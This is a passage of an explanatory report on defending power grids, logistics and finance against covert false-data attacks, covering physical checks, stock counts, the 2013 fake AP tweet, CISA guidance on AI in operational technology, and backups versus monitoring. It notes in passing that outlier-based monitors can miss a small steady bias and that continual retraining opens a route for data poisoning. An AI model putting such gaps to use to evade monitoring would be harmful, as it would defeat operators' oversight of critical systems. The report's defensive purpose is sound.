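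Grids are the easiest of the three sectors to monitor, at least for what is happening now, because electricity obeys physical laws. A grid operator can check whether the power entering a junction matches the power leaving it. False readings that are consistent with each other can pass this check, so the operator also has to protect key meters and track the grid's state over time.

No physical law determines tomorrow's demand, and the operator can check the weather forecast against measured temperatures only afterwards. Suppose genuine forecasts typically miss by about 3°F in either direction. A false shift of 4°F, the largest in the Swiss simulation, would look like ordinary error on any one day. Over ten days, though, independent errors should average out to within about 2°F of zero, so a steady 4°F shift would stand out. An attacker who falsified only the coldest day of the year would escape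 this test, so the operator needs spare generation for that day whatever the forecast shows.

A second weather service would allow a check before the decision, but it adds little if both services start from the same national forecast, as they often do.

### Logistics can send someone to look

Operators can often check a ship's or truck's reported position against a source other than its crew. A port can compare the position a ship broadcasts with radar, and a warehouse can compare a truck's reported route with the time it reached the gate. For aircraft, CANSO describes a check by the company Aireon, which compares the times at which its satellites received the same broadcast. The differences show where the transmission came from, even if the position in the message is false. According to GPS World, the European Union also requires second-generation smart tachographs, which record truck drivers'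 hours and journeys, to use Galileo's signed data.

The stock in a warehouse should equal the previous stock plus deliveries minus shipments. Falsified records can satisfy this equation, but staff can still check them by counting the boxes. If 1% of the records in a 20,000-bin warehouse are false, counting 100 random bins a night has a 63% chance of finding at least one on the first night, and is almost certain to find one within a week. If a thief has altered only five records for expensive goods, each night's count has about a 2.5% chance of including one. Staff should therefore count valuable goods more often.

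Staff can't detect a corrupted forecast of next month's customer orders by counting stock. If the forecast causes shortages, they will notice the shortages but may blame the market.

### Finance and the false tweet of 2013

A bank can reconcile balances and match both sides of a trade, but it has much less to check a price against, because a price is only what buyers and sellers currently accept. If false news persuades enough people to sell, the resulting lower price is still the actual market price.

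In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Stocks fell for two minutes, and the Dow Jones index lost 143 points, or about 1%, according to Press Herald. The S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data cited by Daily Maverick. The AP quickly said the report was false, and prices recovered.

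Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* says that most of the sellers were computers, while Daily Maverick reports more cautiously that some traders blamed automated trading. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* points out that the programs worked as intended. Monitoring uptime and latency would therefore have shown them performing well.

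DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the story never appeared on AP's own news wire, so trading programs had an independent way to check the tweet. A program that waited for the wire to confirm it would not have sold. But if the news had been true, that program would have sold later than its competitors and at a worse price. Each firm bears the cost of waiting, while much of the benefit goes to the market as a whole, so firms acting alone will probably check too little.

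The tweet was an obvious integrity attack that lasted minutes, so it provides no evidence that capable attackers prefer covert corruption. A check on trading inputs has to work before the trade, since the correction a few minutes later didn't help those who had sold at the bottom. The fall was far too small to trigger US market-wide trading halts, which begin when the S&P 500 drops 7%. A firm can set tighter limits, such as a cap on how much a program may sell based on one source.

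If an attacker slowly falsified the data that trading models learn from, the attack would be harder to catch, because no agency would issue a denial. Firms could compare prices from several exchanges, but they have no physical stock to count, as a warehouse does.

### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed guidance for infrastructure is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote jointly. It advises operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, keep a record of its known good state, and set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. It also advises operators to account for the base-rate problem by comparing the expected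 number of false alarms with the number of real events.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human involved, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Some of the advice would need strengthening against a capable attacker. In the guidance's example of a model that predicts when machines need maintenance, the monitor looks for outliers in the predictions, so it could miss a small, steady bias. The guidance also recommends continually updating models with new operating data. This helps with drift, but it gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the models unless someone checks the data first. The agencies do list data poisoning among the threats operators should plan for.

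NIST's report on monitoring lists difficulties rather than instructions. It also includes a warning from workshop experts that companies may avoid monitoring if it is too expensive.

Financial regulators have dealt with related problems for longer. In 2011, US bank regulators told banks to compare their models' outputs with actual outcomes and to have people independent of the developers challenge the models. The regulators were concerned mainly with honest mistakes, but the same comparisons can expose tampering. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to check and reconcile their data when they recover from an incident, which guards against restoring a false record. Separate EU rules require automated trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This limits the damage from false input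 but does not detect it.

### When backups are the better investment

The strongest reason not to spend heavily on monitoring for integrity attacks is that known attackers mostly steal data or stop services. A utility that pays for this monitoring by spending less on backups and manual controls could lose more than it saves.

If an outage hits a utility once every five years and costs $5 million, or $1 million when staff can run the system by hand, keeping that ability saves an average of $800,000 a year. If covert corruption strikes once in 50 years and costs $10 million, monitoring that halves the loss saves an average of $100,000 a year. Corruption would have to strike about once every six years for monitoring to save as much as manual controls. These numbers are invented, and a utility can substitute its own, but manual controls will usually save more if the attack rates and losses are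 close to those in the public record.

The calculation changes once the utility has good manual controls, because a second set would save much less than the first. Some checks against corruption, such as fingerprinting a model file and rerunning 200 test days each night, cost so little that they hardly compete for funding.

Many measures also work against both kinds of attack, and it makes sense to buy those first.

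| Measure | Against an outage | Against false data |
|---|---|---|
| Manual or non-AI fallback | Keeps the service running | Gives staff something to switch to when they distrust the model |
| Older radio navigation aids | Replace a jammed satellite signal | Reveal a spoofed one |
| Old backups kept offline | Restore deleted data | Provide a clean copy for comparison |
| One-way links out of the control network | Make it harder to get in and stop equipment | Make it harder to get in and alter readings |
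| Duplicate servers | Take over when one fails | Little help, as they copy the false data |
| Digital signatures | Little help, and may cause an outage if a key expires | Expose changes made on the way |

A fallback matters even to an operator who worries only about false data. A navigation receiver that correctly rejects a counterfeit signal has no position to report, so detecting the attack causes an outage. The fallback also can't rely on the data that staff distrust. Last week's demand curve, for example, is suitable if the attacker hasn't altered the meter records.

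CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to operate equipment manually. Ukrainian staff used that skill to restore power in 2015 and 2016. Regular practice takes working time but needs no new technology. During a practice exercise, a utility could also test its monitoring by secretly feeding the forecaster false temperatures, with the real schedule protected, and timing how long staff take to notice.

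Companies should keep backups old enough to predate an intrusion. The intruders at the Saudi refinery had about three months before anyone found the altered code, so a company that kept only 30 days of backups might have had no clean copy left. Keeping a few older copies costs little more than storage. Staff should also treat unexplained shutdowns as possible attacks. At first, nobody did so at the refinery or the smaller Polish heating plant.
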